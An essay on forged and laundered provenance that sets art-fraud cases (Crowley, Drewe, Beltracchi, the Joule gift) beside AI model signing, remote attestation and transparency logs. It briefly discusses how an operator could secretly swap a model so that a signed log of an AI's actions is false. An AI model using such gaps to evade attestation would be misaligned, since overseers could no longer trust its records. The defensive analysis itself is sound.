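# Forged and laundered provenance records as a test of AI attestation schemes

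## What a provenance record proves and where it can be falsified

Provenance is the history of where a thing came from and who has held it. Museums and dealers use it to judge whether a painting is genuine and whether the seller has good title. Software companies now apply the same idea to photographs, AI models and the chips that run them, using digital signatures instead of paper. A provenance record is any document, label, log entry or signed file that states such a history. People have falsified these records for art, antiquities, aircraft parts and web certificates, and how the old records failed bears on how far anyone should rely on the new ones.

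Getty's *Ownership/Collecting History*, a guide for museum cataloguers, traces the ownership of a painting that Ser Giuliano di Colino commissioned in 1426 for a church in Pisa. The church had it until the late sixteenth century. The next known owner, Adolph Bayersdorfer of Munich, had it by 1892, about three hundred years later. Count Karol Lanckoronski of Vienna then bought it, "possibly" in 1892. The Nazis looted it from his heirs, who recovered it in 1945 and sold it through a London gallery to the J. Paul Getty Museum in 1979. A gap like the one before 1892 is not in itself a sign of fraud. The National Gallery of Australia's *How to Read Provenance Information* describes an unbroken chain of ownership as extremely rare, partly because sellers often insist on confidentiality. Researchers rebuild most chains afterwards from wills, inventories, letters, auction catalogues and dealers'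 stockbooks.

The Center for Art Law's *New Tools for Old Problems* lists three kinds of evidence available to the buyer of a picture: provenance, a connoisseur's trained eye, and scientific tests. The buyer checks the back of the picture, where labels and marks often name earlier owners. *What to look for on the back of a painting*, from the auction house Christie's, explains that its specialists compare the signature with those in the artist's catalogue raisonné, the scholarly list of everything the artist made. *Collectors' Corner*, from the International Foundation for Art Research (IFAR), refers buyers to the Getty Provenance Index, a database of nearly a million records.

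A company that publishes an AI model's weights, the numbers learned in training, puts them on a download page. NVIDIA's example page lists version 2.0, modified on April 14, 2025, at 131.43 gigabytes, with a "Signed Models" badge beneath. The downloader can check the signature without an expert. IBM, which signs its Granite models but still calls the feature experimental, tells users to make sure that nobody has added, removed or changed a file, and then to run a short program that checks whether a particular IBM identity made the signature. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) turned the format behind such signatures into a common standard, OpenSSF Model Signing. Checking a signature is quicker and far more exact than anything the picture's buyer can do, but it establishes nothing about what went into the training.

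### Forged and laundered

A forged record is false about who made it, when, or what it originally said. Pryor (2026) reports in *Man jailed as Sotheby's due diligence foils antiquities fraud* that a London court sentenced Andrew Crowley to two years in prison for offering Sotheby's four statuettes with false papers. The papers included invoices dated 1976 in the name of K.J. Hewett, a real London dealer. Detectives, working with the FBI, found that the printing technology did not exist in the 1970s and that the typeface dated from 2001. The judge seems to have accepted that Crowley believed the statuettes were ancient, although the expert evidence suggested they were not. A seller can forge papers for an object he thinks is real, so whether the papers are genuine and whether the object is genuine are separate questions.

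Provenance is laundered when later, genuine steps, such as a sale, a loan, a publication or a valid signature, make a false or hidden origin look respectable. *How I became Leonardo da Vinci on the Blockchain* (Eden, 2018) describes how Eden was certified as the painter of the Mona Lisa by Verisart, a company that registered artworks on the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that nobody can later rewrite. Eden supplied an email address and a photograph from Wikipedia. The certificate was not forged, so a check that Verisart had issued it would have passed.

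### Five parts of a provenance system

The picture and the model file look unlike each other, but both sets of papers depend on the same five things.

| Part | The painting | The model file |
|---|---|---|
| First entry: the earliest statement of origin | The 1426 commission | The developer's statement that these files are its model |
| Issuer: whoever makes or signs a record | Owners, dealers, auction houses | The holder of the signing key |
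| Store: where the records sit | Family papers, stockbooks, archives | A signature file beside the weights, sometimes a public log as well |
| Binding: the link from a record to one particular object | Labels, marks, photographs, descriptions | A fingerprint of each file |
| Checking and recall: how a buyer tests a record, and how an issuer withdraws it | Comparison with other sources; scholars drop a work from the catalogue | A program checks the signature; the issuer withdraws the key |

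Each part can fail while the other four work. Eden's prank put a false first entry into a tamper-proof store, which made matters worse because no one could remove the entry. Crowley's invoices misstated their issuer. John Drewe, who sold forged modern paintings in Britain in the 1980s and 1990s, corrupted the store itself by tampering with documents in the Tate's archives.

For physical objects, the weakest part of a provenance record is its binding to the object. Eden pointed out that nothing permanently attaches a digital certificate to a canvas, so an owner can sell a copy with the certificate and keep the original. One of his readers proposed putting a radio tag in the frame, and Eden asked what would stop him from moving the tag to another frame. Computer files don't have this problem because a program can compute the link from the file itself.

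Revocation means withdrawing trust from a key, certificate or record after it has been issued. It matters whenever an issuer makes a mistake or loses control of a key, but it helps only buyers who check for it. A paper certificate, for example, looks the same after its author disowns it.

### Hashes, signatures, certificates and remote attestation

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one of a model's billions of numbers gives a different one. If the hash function is sound, finding another file that matches a given hash would take more computing than is practical.

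A digital signature also ties the record to a person, or at least to a key. The signer has two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. IEEE's *Digital signatures* describes the procedure. The signer's computer hashes the message and runs the hash through a signature algorithm with the private key. The checker uses the public key to recover the signed hash from the signature, hashes the message that arrived, and compares the two. If they match, the signature is valid. The security depends on nobody being able to reverse the hash function or produce a signature without the private key. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* specifies the approved algorithms for the United States government.

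The signer of an AI model signs a list that pairs the path of every file with its hash, according to the project page of *model-signing 1.1.1*, the software that implements the scheme. The checking program first verifies the signature on the list, then hashes the files on the user's disk and compares the hashes with the list. The project can also record each signing in a transparency log, a public record that nobody can alter without others noticing, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains.

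None of this shows whose key it is. A public key is only a number, and anyone can generate a key pair and call it IBM's. A certificate authority is an organisation that checks an applicant in some way, then signs a certificate containing the applicant's name and public key. The buyer's software verifies the authority's signature on the certificate, then uses the public key in it to verify the signature on the file. But something must also vouch for the authority's key. The chain ends at a trust anchor, the person, institution, key or device that a check relies on but does not itself check. NIST's glossary defines a trust anchor as an authority "for which trust is assumed". In web browsers, the anchors are certificate authorities on a list that ships with the software. In the scheme that Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes for models, the user states which identity should have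 signed and which login provider vouches for that identity, so the login provider is one of the things the user has to trust. The painting has anchors too, since a buyer who confirms an invoice against a dealer's stockbook assumes that the stockbook has not been falsified.

An attestation is a signed statement that some fact holds, such as a signed list of model files, and the signature lets others check who made it. Remote attestation is a special case in which a chip signs a report of its own identity and the software it is running, and sends it to a distant checker. Most designs follow the IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, in which an Attester produces the evidence, a Verifier judges it, and a Relying Party acts on the verdict. For instance, a bank's system acting as the Relying Party might refuse to deal with a machine that is not in a known good state.

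Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, describes the steps for a machine with a security chip. As the machine starts up, the chip accumulates measurements of each piece of software in the order it loads, so the final values depend on exactly what ran. The Verifier sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the values so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The Verifier checks the signature and compares the values with reference values for the configuration the operator claims to run. It also needs the chip maker's endorsement that the signing key belongs to a real chip.

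Sokolov tested this on an emulated chip with a stand-in for the model's fingerprint. The checker accepted a good report, flagged a swapped model, rejected an old report as stale, and refused a forged record of the AI's output that came with a genuine report. These results show that the protocol works in emulation but, as Sokolov acknowledges, not how well a real chip would resist tampering by its owner. Sokolov adds that hardware attestation shifts the question of trust to the chip vendor and the independence of the Verifier.

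### What a valid signature shows

A valid signature shows that the holder of a certain private key signed these exact bytes. NIST's *Digital Signatures* page goes slightly further, describing a signature as assurance that "the claimed signatory signed the information" and that nobody has modified it since. To conclude that the key holder is the claimed signatory, a checker has to assume that the certificate authority named the right party and that nobody else had the key. Schneier's "Why Digital Signatures Are Not Signatures" (2000) observes that the mathematics cannot bridge the gap between a person and their computer, which does the signing and may sign something its owner never saw.

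Verifying a provenance record does not show that its claims are true. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025), the web's standard for digital certificates such as licences and degrees, states that verifying a credential "does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein". It distinguishes verification, which tests whether a credential is an authentic and current statement of its issuer, from validation, in which the verifier decides under its own rules whether the issuer's word is good enough for the purpose. Software can do all of the verification, but someone who knows the issuers has to supply the rules for validation.

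In an example from *Witnessd* (2026), a paper on proving how someone wrote a text, Alice signs a document, which proves that she holds the key and stands behind the content. She may still have had a language model write it, then made up a series of drafts and signed each one. Similarly, *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) notes that content credentials, which are signed metadata about how a media file was made, can carry a cryptographically valid label of human authorship on an AI-generated picture. Sokolov argues that a log of what an AI system did can be perfectly signed and still false if the operator has secretly swapped the model, because "the witness is also the suspect". A signed history may also contain only true entries but omit the one that mattered. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) observes that a valid signature establishes neither the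 truth nor the completeness of a recorded history.

Signatures are still worth having. Crowley could use Hewett's name because anyone can print a letterhead. If Hewett's firm had signed its invoices digitally and Sotheby's had known the firm's public key, a forger would have needed the private key or a certificate authority willing to vouch for a false one. A valid signature also attaches a name to a false record, which gives the buyer somebody to pursue. How much that is worth depends on how much the signer has committed to. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, describes levels of model signing, from a bare signature on the files, through records of which models and data a model derives from, to structured statements that a company's software can test against policy. A bare signature commits the developer to little more than the claim that the files are its own.

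### How far papers should move a buyer

Suppose that a buyer faces 100 objects, of which 20 are fake, and that 90% of the genuine ones have papers. That makes 72 genuine objects with papers. If half of the fakes have papers too, 82 objects have papers and 10 of them are fake, which is 12%. The papers have cut the buyer's risk from 20% to 12%. If 90% of the fakes have papers, 90 objects have them and 18 of those are fake, which is 20%, exactly the risk the buyer started with. The papers then tell the buyer nothing, however good they look. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is general:

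| Share of fakes with papers | Objects with papers | Fake among them | Objects without papers | Fake among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72 | 0% | 28 | 71% |
| 10% | 74 | 3% | 26 | 69% |
| 50% | 82 | 12% | 18 | 56% |
| 90% | 90 | 20% | 10 | 20% |
| 100% | 92 | 22% | 8 | 0% |

In symbols, let b be the share of fakes among all the objects, f the share of fakes that have papers and g the share of genuine objects that have them. The share of fakes among objects with papers is then

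bf / (bf + (1 − b)g)

and what the papers are worth depends only on the ratio of f to g. When f is far below g, papers are strong evidence. When the two are equal, papers are worthless, and when every fake has papers and some genuine objects lack them, papers count slightly against an object. A forger does not have to make papers better than the real ones. It is enough that fakes have them as often as genuine objects do.

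The share of fakes among all objects also matters, and nobody knows it for art. Harvard Magazine quoted an estimate by Thomas Hoving, a former director of the Metropolitan Museum of Art, that 40 percent of the works he had examined were fakes or so badly restored or misattributed that they were no better than fakes. If 40 of every 100 objects were fake and half of those fakes had papers, 27% of the objects with papers would be fake. Hoving's estimate is old and covers only the works he examined.

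Language models are probably increasing f. Wilkins's *AI Is a Godsend for Criminals Forging Fake Art* cites Financial Times reporting in which an insurance broker described fraudsters using chatbots to forge invoices, valuations and certificates. One insurance adjuster received dozens of convincing certificates for a collection of paintings and could tell only from clues in the metadata that the whole collection was fake. Some of the false papers in these reports involved no fraud, because collectors had asked a chatbot for a work's history and it had made one up.

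### What caught forgers can teach

The history of forgery covers only the forgers who were caught. Muchnic (2005), in *Carrying on in Corot's name*, repeats a remark by Theodore Rousseau, once chief curator of the Metropolitan Museum, that only the bad forgeries can be discussed, since "the good ones are still hanging on the walls". Bad forgeries can also stay on display for years. National Geographic (2018) reported that more than half of the collection of the Terrus museum in Elne, France, was not by Étienne Terrus, the local painter it is dedicated to. Ten to fifteen of the false pictures had hung on its walls at any one time for several years. The signature on one came off under a visiting expert's glove, revealing a different signature.

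A documented case can therefore show that a particular part of a system can fail, who relied on it, how long the false record lasted and what exposed it, but not how often that part fails. The f in the arithmetic above cannot be estimated from such cases either, because the fakes with the best papers are the least likely to be counted. A list of successful detections also cannot rank the methods of detection. The typeface exposed Crowley, but that case does not show how many forged invoices pass because the forger chose an older typeface. The bias can also run the other way, since newspapers and courts give most attention to elaborate frauds, which may make forgers as a class look cleverer than they are.

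Lessons from paper records also need care when applied to cryptography because different things are easy to copy. Anyone with a printer can imitate a letterhead, but making a good copy of a fifteenth-century panel takes great skill. A model file is easy to copy exactly, and a stolen copy passes the signature check just as an authorised one does. The signature is hard to forge unless someone gets hold of the private key, in which case they can easily produce false signatures that are indistinguishable from genuine ones.

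That last difference removes much of the evidence that has exposed forgers in the past. Paper and ink carry traces of when and how they were made, but no laboratory can tell a signature made with a stolen key from one made by the key's rightful owner. Comparison with records that the forger did not control carries over better. The Art Newspaper, where Pryor's report appeared, looked up the London address on Crowley's 1976 invoice and found no John Crowley registered there in that year. The same check would have worked equally well on an invoice with a valid digital signature.

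## False records planted in trusted archives

Checking an invoice against independent records works only if the forger has not tampered with them. From the mid-1980s to the mid-1990s, John Drewe sold pictures that a hard-up artist named John Myatt painted for him in the style of modern masters. Drewe also altered the holdings of London libraries and archives so that anyone who checked would find the pictures documented there. In *Tainted Archives*, Carter calls the case unprecedented.

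*Art libraries as a source of false provenance* (Houghton, 2003) describes Drewe's fraud from inside one of the institutions he deceived. Beth Houghton was then head of the library and archive at the Tate, which holds Britain's national collection of modern art. She observes that most art forgers have relied on their skill as artists, whereas Drewe put his effort into the documents.

Drewe, whose original name was John Cockett, passed himself off as a nuclear physicist. He had left school at sixteen and worked as a laboratory assistant, according to Buncombe (1999) in *It began with an ad in 'Private Eye'*. Myatt had placed the advertisement, which offered "genuine fakes". Drewe answered it in 1986 and later paid Myatt around £250 a picture.

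### The £20,000 gift

Drewe presented himself to collectors and dealers as a serious researcher and a benefactor of the arts. He offered the Tate two forged paintings attributed to the French artist Roger Bissière, which it politely declined. Houghton attributes the refusal to the paintings' poor quality, but *Exploitation of the Tate Archives* (Bailey, 1998) reports different evidence from Drewe's trial. Sarah Fox-Pitt, the curator responsible for archive acquisitions, testified that the Tate was interested in a Bissière from Drewe until the artist's family raised doubts about it. If she was right, the Tate had reason to wonder about Drewe before it took his money.

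He then gave the Tate Archive £20,000 towards its cataloguing. The gallery wrote back that his generosity had "bowled over" its staff, and Fox-Pitt told the court that they thought he might make another gift of similar size. *The biggest contemporary art fraud of the century* (Bailey, 1999) notes that the trustees thanked him by name in the annual report for 1992–94. Houghton presumes that he gave the money to gain special standing with the archive and to speed up the cataloguing of the collections he wanted to use.

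Accounts differ on whether the gift also gave Drewe access to the archives. Buncombe (1999), in *Art fraud of the century fooled Tate*, wrote that it made him a Fellow of the Tate and so gave him access to its records. Houghton describes him as a registered reader at the Tate and at the National Art Library in the Victoria and Albert Museum (V&A), who also employed others to do research for him. Registered readers could see the papers without making a donation, so the gift probably mattered most for how staff treated him once he was there.

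### What he planted, and who believed it

Houghton lists only a few known cases of tampering. An album in the Tate Archive, showing works that London's Hanover Gallery handled in the 1950s, now contains a photograph of a forged Giacometti. The Tate Library has lost at least two exhibition catalogues, and the National Art Library at least one, and forged catalogues listing forged works replaced them on the shelves. The V&A's *From Artifice to Artefact* (2016) describes one of the swaps. The genuine catalogue lists one Giacometti and has no pictures, while the replacement lists three, including forgeries by Myatt, and illustrates one of them. Drewe also interfered with the records of the Institute of Contemporary Arts (ICA).

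Many of the papers that reached buyers had never been in an archive. Drewe presented them as copies of originals in a well-known collection, whose name made them credible. Some people unknowingly supported his false histories. The Art Newspaper's *The Modernist fakes mountain* (1999) traced how a forged Crucifixion, supposedly by Graham Sutherland, reached a Christie's sale in November 1993. The picture's stated history began with a gift from the artist to the Servites, an order of Catholic friars, in 1956, and included an ICA exhibition in 1967. Drewe had duped the Servites into giving the false history and had put the exhibition into the ICA's records himself. An independent expert had confirmed the picture as Sutherland's, and it sold for £1,437.

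Carelessness alone does not explain why the auction houses accepted Drewe's forgeries. After the trial, Sotheby's stated that it had examined the archive material where possible and had consulted the acknowledged experts on each artist. For a supposed Ben Nicholson gouache that a Leeds collector bought for £4,234 in 1993, the Phillips catalogue cited the Tate's own records. A buyer who checked that reference would have been more convinced that the painting was real. However, one gallery owner told Buncombe that nobody bothers to check the history of a painting worth less than £100,000, and most of Drewe's sold for far less.

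According to Houghton, the pictures "were not even good forgeries". One Nicholson expert, whom she does not name, doubted a work but said he must be mistaken after seeing the paperwork. Sir Alan Bowness, a former director of the Tate and an authority on Nicholson, admitted to Buncombe that he had probably authenticated some of Drewe's works in the early days, and added, "They all had very good provenances." A buyer counts on the expert's eye and the papers as two separate pieces of evidence. If the papers change the expert's mind, the buyer is relying on the papers alone, and in the case Houghton describes they were false.

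### Why archives watched for theft and not for additions

Houghton writes that librarians and archivists give a good deal of attention to security, usually to stop material leaving. They were not looking for someone who might add or swap items in a collection. The Tate's reading room held at most five researchers, sitting close together, with a member of staff a few feet away. Houghton still found it baffling that anyone could have put a photograph into a bound album there. Jennifer Booth, the Tate's archivist, conceded in court that a reader might have been able to take out a page and bring it back on a later visit.

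Archives had reasons to guard against theft more than against planted records. A theft takes something valuable, and the next reader who asks for the item will discover the loss. An addition leaves no gap, and there is often no list on which an extra photograph would stand out, because archives tend to describe their holdings by the box or the volume. Listing every sheet would take decades. An addition also harms a buyer somewhere else, who may never visit the archive.

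Staff and readers also assumed that whatever they found in a national collection was genuine. Before 2005, Britain's National Archives knew of no forgeries among its documents or those of its predecessor. *Himmler assassination documents faked* (2005), a Daily Telegraph story carried by the Taipei Times, reported suspicions about files indicating that Britain had assassinated the Nazi leader Heinrich Himmler. Martin Allen had cited the files in a book. Forensic tests found that five documents were forgeries, and a further investigation found 24 more among those cited in Allen's books, according to the National Archives. Allen said that someone had set him up and that he did not know who. Prosecutors decided in 2006 not to take the case to court. Known forgeries rose from none to 29 within a couple of years, so the earlier clean record was probably due in part to people having little reason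 to test papers they found in government files.

### How the fraud came to light

Specialists in Giacometti, whom forgers have often copied, were the first to grow suspicious. They found a new surge of dubious Giacomettis on the market, with documents that also looked dubious. One was a standing nude that an American, Armand Bartos, had bought for $175,000. A forged catalogue in the National Art Library included an illustration of it. Drewe had also invented a firm, Art Research Associates, and steered the picture's owner to it. The firm authenticated the picture for a fee. According to The Art Newspaper's chronology, the Giacometti Association in Paris saw the painting in June 1995 and expressed concern. The painting went to Sotheby's for sale that October, but the Association had it withdrawn shortly before the catalogue came out. The Association then examined it again and pronounced it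 a fake, and French police seized it in April 1996.

Dealers had received documents as proof of provenance, and Booth was asked to confirm that they were copies of originals in the Tate Archive. She could not find the originals. She first thought that staff had misfiled them or a reader had stolen them, the usual ways an archive loses documents. She suspected only later that the originals had never existed. Drewe benefited because staff at an archive that sometimes loses documents tend to assume that a missing one was lost.

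Booth was also growing uneasy about Drewe himself, but nothing concrete connected him to the forged papers. Houghton records that nobody acted on Booth's reports, "to her great frustration", and Booth's own account, *Dr Drewe* (2003), mentions that her boss called her paranoid. According to Taylor's (2009) review of *Provenance*, by Laney Salisbury and Aly Sujo, the London art squad also showed little interest at first, but Booth persisted, pointing out that many newly surfaced paintings had similar histories. She could see this pattern, unlike a buyer with one picture, because the queries about different pictures all came to her.

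Other warnings reached the police in 1995. Leslie Waddington, a dealer who had been a friend of the painter Jean Dubuffet, telephoned a contact in the art squad that summer because he disliked the look of some pictures up for auction. Peter Nahum, another dealer, had bought a Nicholson called "Mexican" and reported it after concluding it was a fake. Drewe's former partner, Batsheva Goudsmid, also went to the police after he left her. The officers already knew Drewe as an informant. Fourteen months before Waddington's call, he had offered them information about three paintings, two of which proved to be stolen.

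Police arrested Myatt in September 1995, and he agreed to cooperate. Solid evidence that the archives themselves contained forgeries came by luck. The National Art Library owned two copies of one of the catalogues Drewe had swapped, and they did not match because he had replaced only one, not knowing about the other.

### Sentences, and the works nobody has found

Drewe dismissed his lawyers on the second day of the trial and defended himself, claiming that he had sold paintings to fund secret arms deals for foreign governments. In February 1999 the jury convicted him and the judge sentenced him to six years. Myatt, who had confessed and testified for the prosecution, received one year. Taylor reports that Drewe served two years and Myatt four months. In 2012 a court in Norwich sentenced Drewe to eight years for defrauding a retired music teacher of £240,000, according to *Art Fraudster John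 Drewe Jailed for 8 Years* (2012).

Detectives believed that the pair had put about 200 works into circulation. At the time of the sentencing, The Seattle Times' *Art Scam Fooled Experts For Years* (1999) reported that police had found 60 and could not trace about 140. In October 1999 The Art Newspaper reported that more than 60 had been found and at least 110 were still missing. It had separately identified at least 30 suspect works that major auction houses had sold. In Jacques's *John Myatt* (2014), Myatt told an interviewer that the police figure was 120, but refused to identify the works because exposing a picture now owned by "a pension fund or a granny" would help nobody. In 2016 the V&A counted only around 70 recovered. These figures are rough, but they suggest that perhaps ten more works were recovered in the seventeen years after the trial.

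The Tate and the V&A tightened their procedures. Christie's and Sotheby's promised to compensate buyers, although in September 1999 neither would say whether it had paid. Houghton concluded that archives must treat donors like any other user, but admitted that this can be extremely difficult to sustain diplomatically. She left other questions open, such as how far an archive can go in checking readers' identities and whether it can test old documents for authenticity when it acquires them.

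Nobody can say how much Drewe altered, because the institutions had no full record of what their files looked like before he arrived. Buncombe wrote that Drewe had damaged many archives "perhaps irretrievably". Houghton's list covers only the changes that somebody noticed.

### The Joule gift

The Tate has also had trouble with an archive that it accepted openly. In January 2004 Barry Joule, a neighbour and friend of the painter Francis Bacon, gave it more than 1,200 items from Bacon's London studio. They included hundreds of press cuttings, some with pen marks and daubs of paint, and an album of overpainted sketches. The Tate called the gift "as yet unstudied" and promised to catalogue it within three years and then display it. The Art Newspaper's *Tate acquires Bacon archive* (2004) valued the material at around £20 million and reported that Bacon's estate had at first questioned its authenticity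 and ownership.

In June 2022 the Tate offered the collection back. Bailey (2022) reported in *Tate to return Francis Bacon archive* that the Tate cited research by art historians that had raised "credible doubts about the nature and quality of the material". The Tate added that it remained unproven who had made the marks. Much of the research it cited came from the Bacon estate, whose archivist, Sophie Pretorius, had concluded in 2021 that the works were not by Bacon.

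Joule denies this. He told Bailey (2022), in *Tate capitulated to my legal demand*, that he is convinced the material is from Bacon's hand. He says Bacon gave it to him ten days before he died in 1992, and that a witness saw the artist help load it into the car. He called Pretorius's essay "fake news" and complained that she never contacted him. She writes that Bacon never used charcoal, which appears on some of the items, and Joule replies that he was often in the studio and she was not. He also accuses the estate of pressing the Tate not to exhibit the collection, and says the Tate returned it only because his lawyers demanded it.

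The most important difference between this case and Drewe's is that nobody has shown that anyone forged or planted anything. The Tate correctly recorded who gave the material, when, and what the donor said it was. The dispute is over whether the donor's description is right, and reading-room security has no bearing on that. Still, the Tate's acceptance of the collection made its attribution to Bacon look more settled than it was. In 2004 the Tate also acknowledged that museums in Dublin and London had already shown parts of it under Bacon's name, and Joule still cites such exhibitions as support. An exhibition can show that a curator accepted an attribution, but it adds little evidence if the curator was relying on the same donor.

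### How a transparency log works

The Tate and the National Art Library lacked a reliable record of their own past contents. A transparency log provides one for digital records. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for web certificates that Google engineers developed after intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, in 2011. Rekor, Sigstore's log for software and model signatures, is similar. Both rely on Merkle trees, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle.

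Suppose a log has eight entries. The operator's software hashes each entry, then joins the eight hashes in neighbouring pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four. It repeats this to get two hashes and then one, called the root. Changing any entry changes every hash above it, including the root. The operator commits to the full contents of the log by signing and publishing the 32-byte root together with the number of entries and the time.

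Someone who holds entry 3 and the signed root can check that the entry is in the log without downloading the other seven. The operator supplies three hashes, and the checker does the rest:

| Step | Hash from the operator | What the checker computes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entry 4 | The hash of entries 3–4 |
| 2 | Entries 1–2 | The hash of entries 1–4 |
| 3 | Entries 5–8 | The root |

If the result equals the signed root, entry 3 is in the log, because in practice nobody can find other data that hash to the same root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of n entries needs about log₂ n hashes. A log of eight entries needs three, and a log of a million needs 20, which take up 640 bytes.

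A second proof shows that the operator has only added to the log. Suppose a checker saved the signed root when the log had six entries, and it now has eight. The operator supplies the hashes for entries 1–4, 5–6 and 7–8. The checker combines the hashes for 1–4 and 5–6, which should give the old root. The checker then combines 5–6 with 7–8 and joins the result to 1–4, which should give the new root. If both match, the first six entries are unchanged and in the same order, because an operator who had altered, removed or reordered one of them could not supply three hashes that produce both roots.

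Neither proof shows whether an entry is true. Outside monitors have to check that, which they can do because the log is public. A monitor downloads every new entry, rebuilds the tree to confirm the root, and searches for entries that concern it. In Certificate Transparency, an authority sends a certificate to several logs, and each operator returns a signed promise to include it within a set time, usually a day. Chrome and Safari reject new public certificates that lack such promises. The owner of a web address can therefore watch the logs for certificates issued for that address and ask the authority to revoke any it never requested. An authority can still issue a false certificate, but the logs make it very hard to use one without leaving public evidence.

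Rekor works similarly. Each entry holds a file's hash, its signature and, usually, a certificate naming the signer's login identity. Developers can search for signatures under their own identity, and a signature they did not make suggests that somebody else has used the account.

The operator is a weak point in the scheme because it could show one tree to a victim and another to everybody else, and each tree would pass both proofs. People can detect this by comparing roots. If two signed roots for the same number of entries differ, they prove that the operator cheated, and anyone can check this. Some logs also use witnesses, independent parties that countersign a new root only after confirming that it extends the last one they saw. Without root comparison or witnesses, the user is trusting the operator much as a dealer trusted the Tate.

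### Drewe's acts against a log

Suppose the London libraries had photographed every page they held before Drewe arrived and put hashes of the photographs in a public log. Each hash would identify an image file, not the paper itself, so a person would still have to compare the page with its photograph.

| What Drewe did | What the log would have shown |
|---|---|
| Swapped exhibition catalogues | The catalogue on the shelf differs from the logged images |
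| Put a photograph into a 1950s album | The album's logged images do not include it, and a new entry would carry a 1990s date |
| Circulated "copies" of papers no archive held | Nobody can prove that the original is in the log |
| Duped the Servites into vouching for a false history | A valid entry from the Servites |
| Authenticated a fake through an invented firm | A valid entry from the firm |

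The log does very well on the first three. The V&A caught the swapped catalogue because it happened to own a duplicate, and a log would in effect have given every item a duplicate that Drewe could not reach. Booth's problem would also have been easier. A log of this type has no short proof that something is absent, so she would have had to search a full copy of it. But she could have finished that search, whereas with paper records she could never be sure that a sheet was not in the wrong box.

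A log could not have caught the cases in the last two rows, because the Servites and the firm would have been entitled to make their entries. It also would not have settled the dispute over Joule's gift, because it would have fixed the date and contents of the donation but not whether Bacon made the material.

The log also gives limited evidence of backdating, because it shows when someone logged a record, not when someone made it. If an archive had logged its albums in 1993, a page that Drewe added in 1991 would have received the same date and standing as the genuine pages around it. Houghton thought it conceivable that someone had tampered with some of the material before the archives acquired it. The date of the first entry therefore matters a great deal, and Drewe's £20,000 went towards cataloguing, when an archive makes that entry.

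Monitoring would also have been harder than it is for certificates, because a company knows which certificates it has asked for. No one had both a full list of what should be in the Hanover Gallery's records and a reason to look for extras, since the gallery had closed in 1973 and Giacometti, Nicholson and Sutherland were all dead by the late 1980s. The Giacometti specialists and Booth came closest to being monitors. They noticed problems, but the specialists could reject only the works they were shown, and Booth's superiors did not act on what she told them.

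A log would have helped most with the cleanup. After the arrests, an archive could have compared its shelves with the logged images, listed every change, and picked out all the entries that came from Drewe or his researchers. It could not have removed the false entries, which would have stayed in the log like Eden's Mona Lisa entry. It could only have added a notice withdrawing each one, and the owner of a forged Sutherland would have seen that notice only by checking the log again.

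## Invented collections and forged letters of origin

A log or duplicate copy can show that someone changed a record, but not that the record was false from the start. While Drewe tampered with archives, other sellers simply invented a collection or forged a letter, and honest buyers and auction houses then passed the story on.

### The Jägers and Knops collections

Wolfgang Beltracchi, a German painter, forged works by early twentieth-century modernists such as Heinrich Campendonk, Max Ernst and André Derain. His wife Helene, her sister Jeanette Spurzem and a business partner, Otto Schulte-Kellinghaus, helped him sell them. The group claimed that the pictures came from the private collections of the sisters' grandfather, Werner Jägers, and Schulte-Kellinghaus's grandfather, a tailor named Knops, but neither man had collected art.

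In the story, Jägers had bought his pictures before the Second World War from Alfred Flechtheim, a leading German dealer, and hidden them during the war. The group put labels reading "Sammlung Flechtheim" (Flechtheim collection) on the backs of several fakes. Helene also posed as her own grandmother for a photograph with some of the pictures behind her. Flechtheim, who was Jewish, had left Germany in 1933 and died in London in 1937, so a buyer could not simply ask his firm to check its records.

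DW's *Fake masterpieces* (2010) quotes the art historian Henry Keazor on why the invented collection persuaded people. Its pictures had hardly ever been on public view, so they looked like "undiscovered masterpieces". Keazor added that forgers choose works in strong demand, partly because they know experts will be less careful. Some of the fakes were also passed off as real paintings that had disappeared. The old catalogues that listed those paintings often had no photographs, so a genuine entry could not be tied to a particular canvas.

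One of these was *Red Picture with Horses*, which Campendonk had supposedly painted in 1914. The Cologne auction house Lempertz sold it in 2006 for €2.4 million, or €2.88 million with fees, a record for a Campendonk at the time. Henrik Hanstein, who owned Lempertz, told DW that the house had consulted the relevant experts. According to DW, those consulted included the heirs selling the picture.

Michalska, Burns and Rivetti (2011), in *True scale of alleged Beltracchi forgeries revealed*, traced the sales of other fakes. The London and New York dealer Dickinson bought a Derain harbour scene for $2 million in 2000 and sold it to another buyer in the trade. Christie's sold it again in 2007 for £2 million. Its catalogue gave the Knops collection as the provenance and illustrated the Flechtheim label. A picture of cyclists, supposedly by André Lhote, sold for £16,000 at Christie's in 1995 and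 $107,000 at Sotheby's three years later. The actor Steve Martin consigned a false Campendonk to Christie's in 2006, which added a famous and innocent former owner to its provenance.

### A pigment and a label

Artvera's, a Geneva gallery, advised Trasteco, the Maltese company that bought *Red Picture with Horses*, and gave its side of the story in Artdaily's *Swiss-Based Gallery, Artvera’s Gallery, Helps Crack Artwork Forgery Ring in Germany*. Lempertz had sold the picture without a certificate from Andrea Firmenich, who compiled the Campendonk catalogue raisonné, but had promised to supply one. Firmenich refused to issue it without a chemical analysis. In March 2008 the Doerner Institute in Munich found titanium white, a pigment not in use in 1914. Nicholas Eastaugh, a British scientist, confirmed the result that autumn. Trasteco then filed a complaint against Lempertz and informed the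 German police, according to Artdaily's *Cologne-based auction house Lempertz charged in sale of false Campendonk painting*.

Accounts differ on where the pigment was. Michalska (2012), in *How the detection of titanium white gave away Beltracchi*, reported from a lecture by Eastaugh that it was in a painted sketch on the back. A defender could then argue that somebody had added the sketch later. Blumenroth, Nieberle and Heydenreich (2014), in *Möglichkeiten und Grenzen kunsttechnologischer Untersuchungen*, ruled out that argument. They took readings at 50 points on the picture, found titanium at many of them, and showed that it could not have come only from a later repair. Samples contained a crystal form of the pigment that nobody had made before 1938.

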